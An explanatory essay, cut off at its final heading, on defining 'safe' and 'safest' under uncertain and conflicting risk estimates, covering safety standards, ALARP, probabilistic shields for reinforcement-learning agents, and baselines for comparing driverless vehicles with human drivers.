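# What "safest" means when risks are comparative and uncertain, and how autonomous systems should act on conflicting risk estimates

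## What is a risk estimate, and what does it say about safety?

An action is safe if its risk is below an acceptable limit. The safest action available is one with no lower-risk alternative, but its risk may still be unacceptable. Both judgements depend on risk estimates, which are often rough and sometimes conflict. Engineers and decision theorists have worked on this problem for decades. It has become pressing for builders of autonomous systems such as driverless vehicles, because a machine operating without a person at the controls needs a rule for how to act when its estimates disagree.

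### Harm, probability and expected harm

A *harm* is an outcome bad enough to count against safety, but standards differ on what counts. In ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics of road vehicles, harm means physical injury or damage to persons. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards (better known as Guide 51), also includes damage to property and the environment. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that UL 4600, a standard specific to autonomous vehicles, is broader still and includes injured animals. So if a manoeuvre could damage property, an analyst who counts that damage as harm will find more risk in it than one who counts only injuries to people, even if they agree on everything that might happen.

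*Severity* is a number that puts harms on one scale, so that a bruise can be compared with a death. *Probability* is how likely the harm is, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Several things have to go wrong together for harm to occur. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a vehicle that does not brake properly, which causes harm only if a pedestrian is nearby and nothing brings the situation back under control in time.

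*Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, though everyday speech uses the word more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings. Depending on the meaning, lung cancer is a risk, smoking is a risk, or the risk that a smoking-related disease shortens a smoker's life is about 50%. Professional risk analysts mostly use the word to mean *expected harm*, which is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over all the outcomes. This meaning entered risk analysis in 1975 with an American study of nuclear reactor safety.

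In an invented example, a delivery robot crossing a car park has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bruising someone (severity 1) and a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking someone's leg (severity 50).

Expected harm = (0.001 × 1) + (0.00001 × 50) = 0.001 + 0.0005 = 0.0015

The broken leg is a hundred times rarer than the bruise but still supplies a third of the total. That share depends on its severity of 50, which someone chose rather than measured. With a severity of 200, it would supply two thirds. The total of 0.0015 is also an average over many crossings, so it does not forecast the outcome of any single one.

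When every outcome is equally severe, the risk is just the probability. IEC (2022), an overview of the IEC 61508 standard for safety equipment such as railway signalling and emergency shut-down systems, describes a hazard that would kill one person about every 10 years. A protective device cuts the risk by a factor of 80, to one death in about 800 years, without making the accident any less severe. Expected deaths per year fall from 0.1 to 0.00125.

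### Chance and ignorance

A probability can express either chance or a lack of knowledge. The chance of rolling a six with a fair die is 1 in 6, and studying the die for another month will not change that. Whether the die is fair is already settled, but the player may not know the answer. Uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, including doubt about the probabilities themselves, is called *epistemic uncertainty*.

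The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who does not know whether grass snakes are poisonous. That person is uncertain about being poisoned by one but runs no risk of it, because the species has no poison. For a driverless vehicle, whether a cyclist will swerve in the next two seconds is close to chance, while whether the left camera is misreading the lane markings is a fact about the camera that better diagnostics could establish.

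Decision theorists sort choices by how much the decision-maker knows about the probabilities. In a decision "under risk", the decision-maker knows the relevant probabilities. (This is another meaning of "risk", so "with known probabilities" is clearer.) In a decision "under uncertainty", the probabilities are unknown or only partly known, as when a forecaster can say only that the probability of rain is between 0.1 and 0.4. Strictly speaking, almost every real decision belongs to the second group. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that the only clear cases of known probabilities are textbook examples with dice and coins stipulated to be fair. Elsewhere, people treat a probability as known because doing so makes the problem manageable.

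Treating a risk estimate as a known quantity is often a sensible simplification. An engineer can more or less take a component's failure rate as given if the component has a long, well-documented service record. For a new type of component, the engineer has only expert guesses, which need constant revision, even though the two figures may look identical on paper.

The simplification can also produce large errors. Another of the encyclopedia's examples has three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 probability of failure. Multiplying gives a one in a billion probability that all three fail together, but this assumes that the valves fail independently, which the final figure does not show. One fire could destroy all three, or one maintenance crew could make the same mistake on each, so the answer may be wrong by orders of magnitude even though the multiplication is correct.

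An expert's precise estimate does not make an unknown probability known, since experts have been wrong before. Hansson observes that, for an outsider, the possibility of expert error may be the largest part of the danger in a complex technology. How much of this doubt a person can reasonably ignore seems to depend on the stakes. In Hansson's example, a man searching for mislaid ammunition opens a revolver, checks it carefully and concludes that it is empty. He would say he *knows* it is unloaded. But if somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he refuses, and this is not irrational. People easily reopen settled questions like this, but a machine will do so only if a designer has decided in advance when it should.

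A *risk estimate* is a figure that a model, sensor or person gives for the risk of an action. Two estimates for the same action in the same situation can differ because they draw on different data or make different assumptions.

### The limit that makes a risk acceptable

Even a good risk estimate cannot establish that something is safe without a limit to compare it with. Engineering definitions of safety include such a limit. IEC 61508 defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", ISO 26262 as "absence of unreasonable risk", and Guide 51 as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The choice of adjective matters little, since Guide 51 treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms and ISO 26262 explains an unreasonable risk as one judged unacceptable. Some writers hold that safety takes more than low risk, but these definitions require only that risk stay within a limit.

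ISO/IEC Guide 51 distinguishes *risk analysis*, which means identifying hazards and estimating their risk, from *risk evaluation*, which means deciding whether that risk exceeds the tolerable level. The guide also warns against reading "safe" as protection from all hazards, and recommends avoiding the word where it adds nothing. For example, it prefers "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", which sounds like a promise that the wearer won't be hurt.

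The definitions are vague about who sets the limit. Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". It lists several factors that can determine this level, including cost effectiveness and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable. These factors can conflict, and the guide does not rank them or specify who should decide between them. ISO 26262 refers to "valid societal moral concepts", which is no more specific. The new edition of IEC 61508 will not settle the matter either, judging by the draft of its vocabulary, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). According to its introduction, the document does not set how reliable any particular safety function must be or prescribe a way to work that out. IEC vocabulary for electrical energy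 storage states that people should define intolerable risk "case by case".

The vagueness is reasonable, because the same general standard has to serve chemical plants, cranes and medical devices, and one number would not suit them all. The right level of risk also changes, and ISO/IEC call for reviewing it whenever new technology makes further improvement affordable. Still, somebody has to choose the level. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a proposal for representing risk explicitly in automated driving, has developers specify acceptance criteria that respect the moral concepts of the target market. It seems to follow that the same vehicle, with the same level of risk, could be safe in one country and unsafe in another. Under UL 4600, the choice belongs to whoever writes the *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe. Koopman and Widen note how much latitude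 this gives the writer, who may well be the company that wants to sell the vehicle. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a minister to set principles for what is "acceptably safe", with a careful and competent human driver as the minimum.

Habli (2025) argues in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that whether a risk is acceptable is a social question, not a technical one. The answer depends on who is accepting the risk and what other considerations apply, and the people exposed to it, or representatives they trust, should help decide. This view fits the definitions better than any attempt to derive a numerical limit from them. Better sensors or more test miles can improve the risk estimate, but they don't determine how many injuries are acceptable.

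People can also easily be unclear about whether the limit applies to each hazard or to the total risk. Koopman and Widen report that carmakers tend to check hazards one at a time, and ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to calculate the total. Suppose the limit is 1 in 500,000 per trip and a vehicle has forty separate hazards, each with a risk of 1 in a million. Each hazard is within the limit, but together they exceed it, at about 1 in 25,000. UL 4600 addresses the overall risk instead.

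Leaving the limit out altogether is worse. One German regulation requires that the operation of autonomous vehicles not "endanger the life and limb of persons", with no qualification. Nolte and colleagues point out that, read literally, this would ban the vehicles, since some risk always remains. Other passages allow residual risk, so developers have to guess which reading a court would follow.

Practitioners do not agree on what the word means either. In *What is safety?*, Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell (2025) asked 518 people that question, mainly in North American construction, utilities, and oil and gas, and found no single definition. The respondents were volunteers, so the proportions in their answers are weak evidence about practitioners in general. But about half were safety professionals and 45% had more than 20 years' experience, so they would probably have known a settled meaning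 if there were one.

### How an autonomous system arrives at an estimate

An *autonomous system* chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Under the British act, a vehicle drives "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to stepping in immediately.

Such a vehicle typically starts by using sensor data to model where the road is, what else is on it, and how fast everything is moving. It then lists its options, usually as *trajectories*, which are paths that specify where the vehicle would be at each moment. For each trajectory, it predicts what other road users will do and estimates how likely a collision is. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) describes one way to prepare for this evaluation, using a risk map of the surroundings that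 changes over time and guides the search for a path.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm, which ranges from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). Each trajectory has a separate risk value for each road user. If a trajectory has a 0.002 probability of hitting a cyclist, and the estimated harm is 0.6, the cyclist's risk is 0.0012. The vehicle can then choose the trajectory with the lowest risk, or discard those above a limit and choose among the rest on other grounds, such as speed.

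In practice, estimating the collision probability is harder than the multiplication. The planner calculates collision probabilities for many successive moments, and these are not independent. If the cyclist turns left, a collision becomes more likely at both one second and 1.1 seconds, so adding the probabilities counts the same accident more than once. The predictions are also a major source of error.

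Much of the uncertainty in these calculations is epistemic. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) uses probabilities to describe the positions of other road users, because the vehicle does not know exactly where they are. Even a likely near miss therefore carries some risk, and a vehicle that minimises risk will usefully keep further away from things it cannot locate well. However, the resulting risk estimate combines ignorance and chance in a single number, which does not show how much each contributes.

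The estimate also covers only the uncertainties that the model represents. Koopman and Widen describe an accident in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but hit the pedestrian and stopped. The robotaxi then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging them underneath. Pulling over is normally cautious, but its risk cannot be calculated correctly if the pedestrian is missing from the model. Staying put can also be dangerous, because a vehicle that stops to avoid a crash can hold up a fire engine. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis getting in their way.

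### The shuttle

The rest of the discussion uses one example, with fictional figures. A driverless shuttle is carrying passengers when one of its sensors begins to fail. It can stop in its lane, pull over, or continue slowly to the next exit. For each action, two models, A and B, estimate how many serious injuries would result if the shuttle took it in 100,000 such situations. The injuries are all equally severe, so risk here is the probability of injury, and a figure of 50 means 0.0005, or 0.05%.

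| Action | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 50 | 50 |
| Pull over | 10 | 100 |
| Continue slowly to the next exit | 25 | 60 |

Model A ranks pulling over safest, while model B ranks stopping in the lane safest.

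## Is the safest available action a safe one?

By model A's figures, pulling over is the shuttle's safest option. Under the engineering definitions, it is also safe only if its risk is within a limit that the standards leave vague. A comparative definition would remove the limit: *an action is safe if no available alternative has lower risk*. "Safe" and "safest" would then mean the same thing, and nobody would have to decide how many injuries are acceptable.

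### The argument for a comparative definition

The case for this definition goes as follows:

1. Every action carries some risk.
2. "Safe" has to guide choice, so it must apply to some actions and not to others.
3. So "safe" cannot mean free of risk, because then it would apply to nothing.
4. So "safe" means having the lowest risk available.

Premise 1 is close enough to true, because an action can be free of one particular risk but hardly ever of all risks. Premise 2 is reasonable for a word that people use when deciding what to do. Step 3 follows from the two premises.

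Step 4 does not follow, because a fixed limit above zero also guides choice. Suppose the limit for the shuttle is 20 injuries in 100,000. On model A's figures, pulling over (10) is safe, while continuing (25) and stopping in the lane (50) are not. We can reach that result without comparing the three actions with each other. The premises rule out only a limit of zero.

Fixed limits are also common in practice. According to *The Concept of "Acceptable Risk" Applied to Road Safety Risk Level* (2021), medicine, aviation, rail and workplaces use predefined levels of acceptable risk, apparently because the people exposed are passive. Road traffic has been an exception, because people have traditionally seen road users as active participants who accept the current risk. The chapter argues that this view is mistaken in most cases. The view is hard to defend for passengers in a driverless shuttle,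 who do none of the driving.

A fixed limit sometimes gives no guidance. If the limit were 5 in 100,000, none of the shuttle's actions would be safe under either model, and the shuttle would still have to do something. A defender of the comparative definition could raise this as an objection, but the word "safest" can already pick out the action with the lowest risk without implying that it is safe. Knowing that no action is safe also gives the operator a reason to add a fourth option or to keep shuttles with that sensor off the road. Under the comparative definition the operator would never find this out, because some action always has the lowest risk and would therefore count as safe.

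### Three test cases

Suppose an airliner loses both engines over a city. Ditching in the river has a 30% chance of killing people on board, and gliding back to the runway has a 60% chance. Ditching is safe under the comparative definition, but neither option is safe under any plausible fixed limit. The pilot should ditch under either definition, but the fixed limit describes the situation better. Someone could say "ditching was the safe thing to do", using "safe" in roughly the comparative sense, but few people would tell the passengers that ditching is safe.

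Adding a reckless alternative, such as flying under a bridge with a 95% chance of deaths, rightly changes nothing under either definition. Looser comparative definitions do worse. If "safe" meant "less risky than the average option", gliding back, at 60%, would be unsafe, because the original average is 45%. The bridge option raises the average to about 62%, so gliding back would become safe merely because a worse option was added.

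The lowest-risk definition has the opposite weakness, because removing options can make an action count as safe. If the river is frozen and the pilot has only the runway and the bridge, gliding back at 60% is safe by definition. This matters for autonomous systems because they choose from a list of options they generate themselves. If a planner overlooked the best trajectory, the second-best would count as "safe", and the worse the planner was at finding options, the more easily its actions would qualify. Under a fixed limit on risk, whether an action is safe doesn't depend on which other options the planner found.

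The last case is the invention of something safer. Suppose a heater starts a fire in 1 in a million homes a year, and another company releases one that does so in 1 in 2 million. Under the comparative definition, the old heater becomes unsafe as soon as its owners can buy the new one, even though nothing about it has changed. The same would happen if the new heater lowered the risk by only one in a billion. Under a fixed limit, the new heater's release doesn't affect whether the old one counts as safe.

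It seems wrong to say that the old heater became unsafe as soon as a safer kind appeared, but less wrong twenty years later, when the new kind is cheap and everyone has one. ISO/IEC's advice to review the tolerable level of risk when technology improves fits both reactions, because the old heater stays safe until somebody lowers that level.

### How people use the word

Everyday language might seem to favour the comparative definition. In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015) found that people often use "safe", "secure" and "risky" in comparative form, as in "safer". They take this as evidence against treating safety as absolute, or all-or-nothing.

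The finding does count against the idea that "safe" means free of risk, and it suggests that safety comes in degrees. But it doesn't show that the safest option is safe. "Tall" has a comparative form too, and the tallest child in a nursery is not a tall person. What counts as tall depends on whether the comparison is with other four-year-olds or with adults, and a "safe motorcycle" may similarly be more dangerous than an unsafe bus. (What to compare with is a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

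Safety can come in degrees and still require risk to stay within a limit, since a limit is a point on a scale. A page on aviation hazards from Transportstyrelsen, Sweden's transport agency, uses both ideas. It describes safety as the opposite of risk, so high safety means low risk, and it quotes a definition from the International Civil Aviation Organization that, like the engineering ones, requires an acceptable level of risk.

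The way people use the word "safe" probably can't settle its definition. Boholm and colleagues found so many senses of "safe" and "safety" that they consider a single definition extremely difficult, and they found that people seldom use "risk" in a numerical sense. An engineer who defines "safe" by a numerical limit is therefore choosing a meaning for a purpose, and that choice should be judged by how well it serves the purpose.

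### Limits that depend on the alternatives

British safety law combines a limit on risk with a comparison between the risk and what it would take to reduce it. It requires risk to be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). The principle comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to provide safe equipment and systems of work "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 court ruling, an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert.

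Suppose a machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing its operator, and a better guard would halve that. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the guard is worth 0.00005 × £2 million, or £100 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a guard that costs more than that. The "grossly disproportionate" test favours safety, so the employer might have to pay up to, say, three times as much. There is no agreed multiple, and Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, recommends arguing each case on its circumstances.

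If the only guard on the market costs £1,000 a year, the employer can do without it, and the machine's risk is already ALARP. If someone then brings out an equally good guard for £250, the risk is no longer ALARP, although the machine is as dangerous as before. So the limit depends on what else is available, much as in the heater example. But here cost also counts, so a slightly safer alternative at an enormous price does not make the existing machine unacceptable.

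ALARP has the same problem in emergencies as the comparative definition. If nothing practicable would reduce a risk further, it is as low as reasonably practicable, however high it is. The Health and Safety Executive addresses this with a separate framework that sets an absolute limit, above which a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits. Below that limit, people can tolerate a risk for its benefits if it is ALARP. If the risk is very low, the regulator would not usually ask for further reductions, though the legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions still applies.

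The European Commission once objected to the comparative part of Britain's rule, the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". It argued that they weakened a European directive that requires employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect of their work. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007.

### Absolute and relative limits in software

Programmers face the same choice when they write a *shield*, a program that blocks an autonomous system's action when the calculated risk exceeds a threshold. The *agent*, the part of the system that chooses actions, proposes one, and the shield either allows it or replaces it with a permitted action. Shields are especially useful when the agent learns by trial and error (*reinforcement learning*), because the trials can be dangerous.

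Classical shields block every action that has any probability, however small, of leading to harm. As Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) observe in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, this can mean blocking most actions. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model that gives the probability of each result of each action in each situation.) Classical shields in effect define "safe" as free of risk, and they fail for the same reason that definition does.

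A less strict shield needs a threshold, which can be absolute or relative. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) compares the two using the probability that an action avoids harm. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the best available action avoids harm with probability 0.75. An absolute shield permits any action that avoids harm with probability at least 0.6. A relative shield lowers the minimum to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so it can permit an action that has a 0.55 probability of ending in harm.

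The absolute threshold is stricter here, which Cano Córdoba considers an advantage in critical situations. Its drawback is that sometimes no action meets it, in which case he recommends that the shield choose the action most likely to avoid harm. It is also sensible in the airliner case to apply the limit when some action meets it, and otherwise to take the safest action without calling it safe.

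Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, chose a relative threshold because in some situations every action is very risky. But they applied the ratio to the probability of harm. Their shield permits an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (lowest available risk)

where δ is a number from 0 to 1. Setting δ to 1 permits only the safest actions, setting it to 0 permits everything, and setting it to ½ permits any action with at most twice the lowest risk.

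It makes a great difference whether the ratio applies to harm or to avoiding harm. Suppose the best action has a risk of 1 in 10,000, so it avoids harm with probability 0.9999. A ratio of 0.6 on avoiding harm requires only 0.6 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.6, which admits a risk of about 40%. That is 4,000 times the lowest risk. This table gives the highest risk that each rule would permit:

| Lowest available risk | Absolute: avoid harm with probability at least 0.6 | Relative: at least 0.6 times the best probability of avoiding harm | Relative: at most twice the lowest risk |
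|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | No action passes | 82% | Every action passes |
| 25% | 40% | 55% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 40% | About 40% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 0 |

Neither relative rule works well everywhere. A ratio on avoiding harm is far too lax where harm is rare, as it usually is for a vehicle. A ratio on harm is strict there, but it permits everything once the lowest risk reaches 50%. It also permits no risk when some action has a risk of zero. This happened in experiments by Heck and colleagues. Harm was always avoidable at the start, so the ratio on harm permitted no risky choices at any setting and behaved just like a classical shield.

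The shuttle shows another peculiarity. Apply "at most twice the lowest risk" to each model in turn:

| Action | Model A (lowest 10, limit 20) | Model B (lowest 50, limit 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 50, blocked | 50, permitted |
| Pull over | 10, permitted | 100, permitted |
| Continue slowly to the next exit | 25, blocked | 60, permitted |

Only pulling over passes under both models, yet its risk under model B is 100, the highest figure in the table. With an absolute limit of 60, stopping and continuing would each pass under both models, but pulling over would fail under model B.

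The relative rule gives this result because of one low number, model A's estimate of 10 for pulling over. That estimate makes pulling over look good and also sets the limit that rules out the other actions. If it were 20, the limit under model A would be 40, and continuing slowly would also pass under both models. So a relative threshold is very sensitive to an underestimate of the lowest risk. When models disagree, a shield can't simply apply a relative rule to each one and keep whatever passes.

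### When acceptable steps add up to an unacceptable total

So far, the limits have applied to one action at a time. An autonomous system takes a great many actions, and their risks accumulate. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one harm in 1,000 actions is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. Keeping the total to 1 in 1,000 would require a limit of about 1 in a million per action. If the harms share a cause, such as a misaligned camera, they tend to come in clusters. The probability of at least one is then lower than 63%, but a bad day brings several.

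Relative thresholds have the same problem. Cano Córdoba describes a situation with two actions. One almost certainly ends the danger, and the other either causes harm or returns the system to where it started. Suppose the second action has a 40% chance of causing harm each time. A shield with a ratio of 0.6 on avoiding harm permits it, because the calculation assumes that the system will act as safely as possible afterwards. But the system can choose the same action again, and the shield will permit it again. After ten attempts, the chance of having avoided harm is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A stricter ratio doesn't solve this. Cano Córdoba shows that the total probability of harm can come arbitrarily close to 1 even when the ratio is very close to 1.

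Jansen and colleagues recognised that a series of bad choices could make harm highly likely. They considered assuming the worst about every later choice instead. That would give a real guarantee, but the shield might become too restrictive or permit no action at all.

They tested their own, more lenient shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase them. The shield looked ten steps ahead. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, it raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In the largest, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, though the shield improved its score. Ten steps were too few to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player, because the mistake that left only dangerous moves had been made more than ten steps earlier.

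One response is to judge whole manoeuvres. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light. Accelerating may be safe at that moment but leave too little room to stop if the light turns red. The paper's method estimates the probability that a manoeuvre will be safe from beginning to end. For any one way the manoeuvre might unfold, this is the product of the probabilities that each step is safe. Three steps with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 give about 0.85, which is lower than for any single step. The method then averages over the different ways the manoeuvre might unfold. It learns these averages from experience, so it doesn't need a complete model of the surroundings.

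In a simulated city, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a military zone and, at school time, pedestrians. When the researchers trained the safety estimates in advance, the agent committed almost no violations while learning its route. When it learned the estimates and the route together, it committed 87% fewer violations than an agent that chose among the same manoeuvres without a shield. However, the researchers assumed correct safety rules and noise-free sensors. The method makes dangerous manoeuvres less likely but doesn't limit them, and the risks of successive manoeuvres still add up.

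### Why no shield can do everything

The obvious remedy is to set a limit on the whole run, from the start of a task to its end. For instance, a drone might have to complete its deliveries with at most a 20% chance of a crash. Heck and colleagues asked what a shield could achieve with a limit of this kind. There are two things that one would want from it:

- *Safety*: whatever the agent tries to do, the probability of harm over the whole run stays within the limit.
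- *Permissiveness*: if an agent's policy already keeps within the limit, the shield never interferes. (A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does in every situation that might arise.)

When the limit is zero, a classical shield has both properties. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are situations in which no shield can have both.

Their example is very simple. Let the limit be 50%. Chance sends the agent down a left branch or a right branch, with equal probability. On each branch, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that certainly causes harm. There are four policies:

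| On the left branch | On the right branch | Probability of harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | 0 | Yes |
| Harmful | Harmless | 50% | Yes |
| Harmless | Harmful | 50% | Yes |
| Harmful | Harmful | 100% | No |

Suppose the agent is on the left branch and proposes the harmful action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the policy in the second row, which is within the limit. If the shield permits it, the shield must block the harmful action on the right branch, or else it would allow the fourth policy. But that interferes with the policy in the third row. So the shield can't be both safe and permissive.

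The probability of harm over the whole run depends on what the agent would have done on the other branch, but the shield observes only the branch the agent is on. More accurate risk estimates would not fix this, because every probability in the example is already known exactly.

Since no shield can have both properties, Heck and colleagues devised shields that fully have one. The *optimistic* shield calculates risk as if the agent would have taken the safest action on every path it didn't follow. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken on the path it did follow, and intervenes when the total would exceed the allowance. It never interferes with a policy that is within the limit, but it can allow a policy that exceeds it. In the two-branch example, it permits the harmful action on the left because half of all runs go left, so harm there uses up exactly the permitted 50%. It permits the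 harmful action on the right for the same reason, so harm is certain.

The *pessimistic* shield calculates risk as if the agent would have taken the most dangerous action on every other path. It always keeps the risk within the limit, but it blocks many acceptable actions. In the example, it blocks the harmful action on both branches, so the probability of harm is zero, although the limit allows 50%.

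Between these extremes, a shield could permit the harmful action on one branch and block it on the other. This uses the whole limit without exceeding it, but someone or something has to choose the branch. Heck and colleagues' *online* shield chooses by order of arrival. It first permits only the safest actions. After each run, it checks the agent's proposed choices in turn and adds each one to the permitted list if the worst policy then possible would still be within the limit. A poor choice proposed early can therefore use up the allowance that a more useful one would need later.

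The shield also has to wait until the run ends to update the list. If it updated the list during a run, it could approve the harmful action on whichever branch the agent was on, and the total would be 100% again.

The researchers tested the shields in simulations, including one in which a drone makes deliveries among obstacles and other drones. These are the results for a "greedy" agent, which pursued its deliveries without regard for safety, when the limit was 20%:

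| Shield | Probability of harm | Share of proposed actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 100% |
| Optimistic | 59% | 97% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 16% |
| Online | 20% | 73% |

The optimistic shield left the probability of harm at almost three times the 20% limit, while the pessimistic shield overruled the agent about five times out of six. The online shield kept the probability just under the limit and permitted most of what the agent proposed. A simpler rule, which permits any action whose risk is within a fixed margin of the lowest, did even better in this test, with a 14% probability of harm and 92% of actions permitted. But this rule gives no guarantee. In the other drone simulation, which had the same limit, it blocked nothing and the greedy agent's probability of harm reached 24%.

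A pessimistic shield restricts some agents more than others. Heck and colleagues also trained a "timid" agent to prefer safe choices, and in the same simulation as the table, the pessimistic shield permitted 99% of its actions. It may therefore be easier to train an agent that rarely proposes dangerous actions and use a pessimistic shield for the exceptions than to find a clever shield for a reckless agent.

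The shields' guarantees also cover only the calculated risk, so if the drone's model underestimates the probability of a crash, the real total risk can be well above 20%.

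## Safer than what?

"Safer" compares two things, but people often name only one of them. A carmaker that calls its new model safer may mean safer than last year's model, a rival's model or taking the bus. The option used for comparison is the *baseline*, and changing it can reverse the conclusion.

Suppose a driverless taxi has 3 injury crashes per million miles in a city where human drivers average 4. The taxi is safer than the average driver, but that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If they do 10% of the driving and have 40% of the crashes, the remaining, careful drivers have 2.4 crashes in 0.9 million miles, or about 2.7 per million, which is lower than the taxi's rate.

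Which baseline is right depends on what would happen otherwise. For a man who would drive home drunk, it is his own drunk driving. For a city where taxis would replace a cross-section of all driving, it is the average driver, and for passengers who would have taken the bus, it is the bus. (For a single action, the baseline can also be doing nothing.)

### What the law compares driverless cars with

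Most rules for driverless cars compare them with a human driver, though usually not an average one. UN Regulation 157 covers vehicles in which a person must be ready to take over when asked, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles that don't need such a person. Both define an unreasonable risk as a risk higher than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

Nolte and colleagues point out that this leaves open what to measure. Under the UN regulation, a manufacturer could compare accident statistics, traffic violations or effects on traffic flow. Unlike the UN regulation, the EU regulation ties the comparison to the conditions the vehicle is designed for. This matters because a vehicle that drives only on dry motorways should have to outperform people driving on dry motorways.

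Newer UN rules keep the human baseline. A January 2026 draft required automated driving systems both to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This wording suggests that matching a human may not be enough. UN News (2026) reports that the rules announced in June contain both requirements, and that manufacturers must keep monitoring performance after deployment.

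Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes two comparisons, summarised in the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government's safety principles must hold vehicles to at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver, and must aim to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. A fleet could pass the first test and fail the second if its vehicles drove well but drew so many people off buses that total injuries rose.

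The government published draft principles in June 2026. Its press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), promises a higher standard than the average human driver. That may be a loose description of a careful and competent driver, but the two standards are different, and the taxi in the example above would meet only the easier one. BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, expects the final principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

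Germany has several baselines. In 2017 an ethics commission set up by the transport ministry called for a "positive balance of risks", meaning that automated driving should cause less harm than human driving. The commission had other conditions, such as not using personal characteristics to choose victims in an unavoidable crash, but Koopman and Widen observe that the car industry usually singles out the balance of risks. One passage of a later German regulation prohibits vehicles from significantly endangering people beyond the general risk typical of local traffic. Another calls for tests showing that they are *safer* than human-driven vehicles. As Nolte and colleagues note, these are different targets. A vehicle exactly as safe as local traffic would meet the first but not the second.

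A careful driver is a sensible baseline for a law, but a careful driver's crash rate is very hard to measure. Calculating a crash rate requires both the number of crashes and the number of miles driven. Police may record that a driver who crashed was drunk, but nobody records the miles that drunk drivers cover without crashing, so nobody can subtract those miles from the total. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, gives this as a reason for comparing its fleet with all human drivers in the same areas. It uses a model of a sober, attentive driver to test how well its software avoids collisions, but it has no real-world crash rate for such drivers. The published statistics therefore use average drivers as the baseline, even though the legal standard is a careful driver.

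### A misleading total

Even with an agreed baseline, a comparison of totals can point the wrong way. Suppose these are the crashes per million miles for human drivers and a driverless system:

| | Human drivers | Driverless system |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 1 | 0.9 |
| City streets | 4 | 3.6 |

The system is 10% safer on both kinds of road. But suppose humans do 80% of their driving on motorways and the system does only 20%.

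Humans: (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 4) = 1.6

System: (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 3.6) = 3.06

The system now looks almost twice as dangerous, because it does most of its driving where everybody crashes more. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The remedy is to ask how often humans would crash if they drove where the system drives:

(0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 4) = 3.4

Against 3.4, the system's 3.06 is 10% lower, as it should be.

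The same effect can make a bad system look safer than human drivers. If a system is 20% worse than humans on both kinds of road (1.2 and 4.8) but does 95% of its driving on motorways, its overall figure is 1.38, compared with 1.6 for humans. A company could get this result without being dishonest if it started with the easiest routes.

Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* lists other things that can differ besides roads, including weather, the age of the car and the mix of drivers. A new robotaxi with the latest airbags and automatic braking, driving slowly on good roads, has an unfair advantage over a human population that includes teenagers in twenty-year-old cars. An analyst can correct for such a difference only if somebody has recorded it for both sides.

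### How Waymo compares with human drivers

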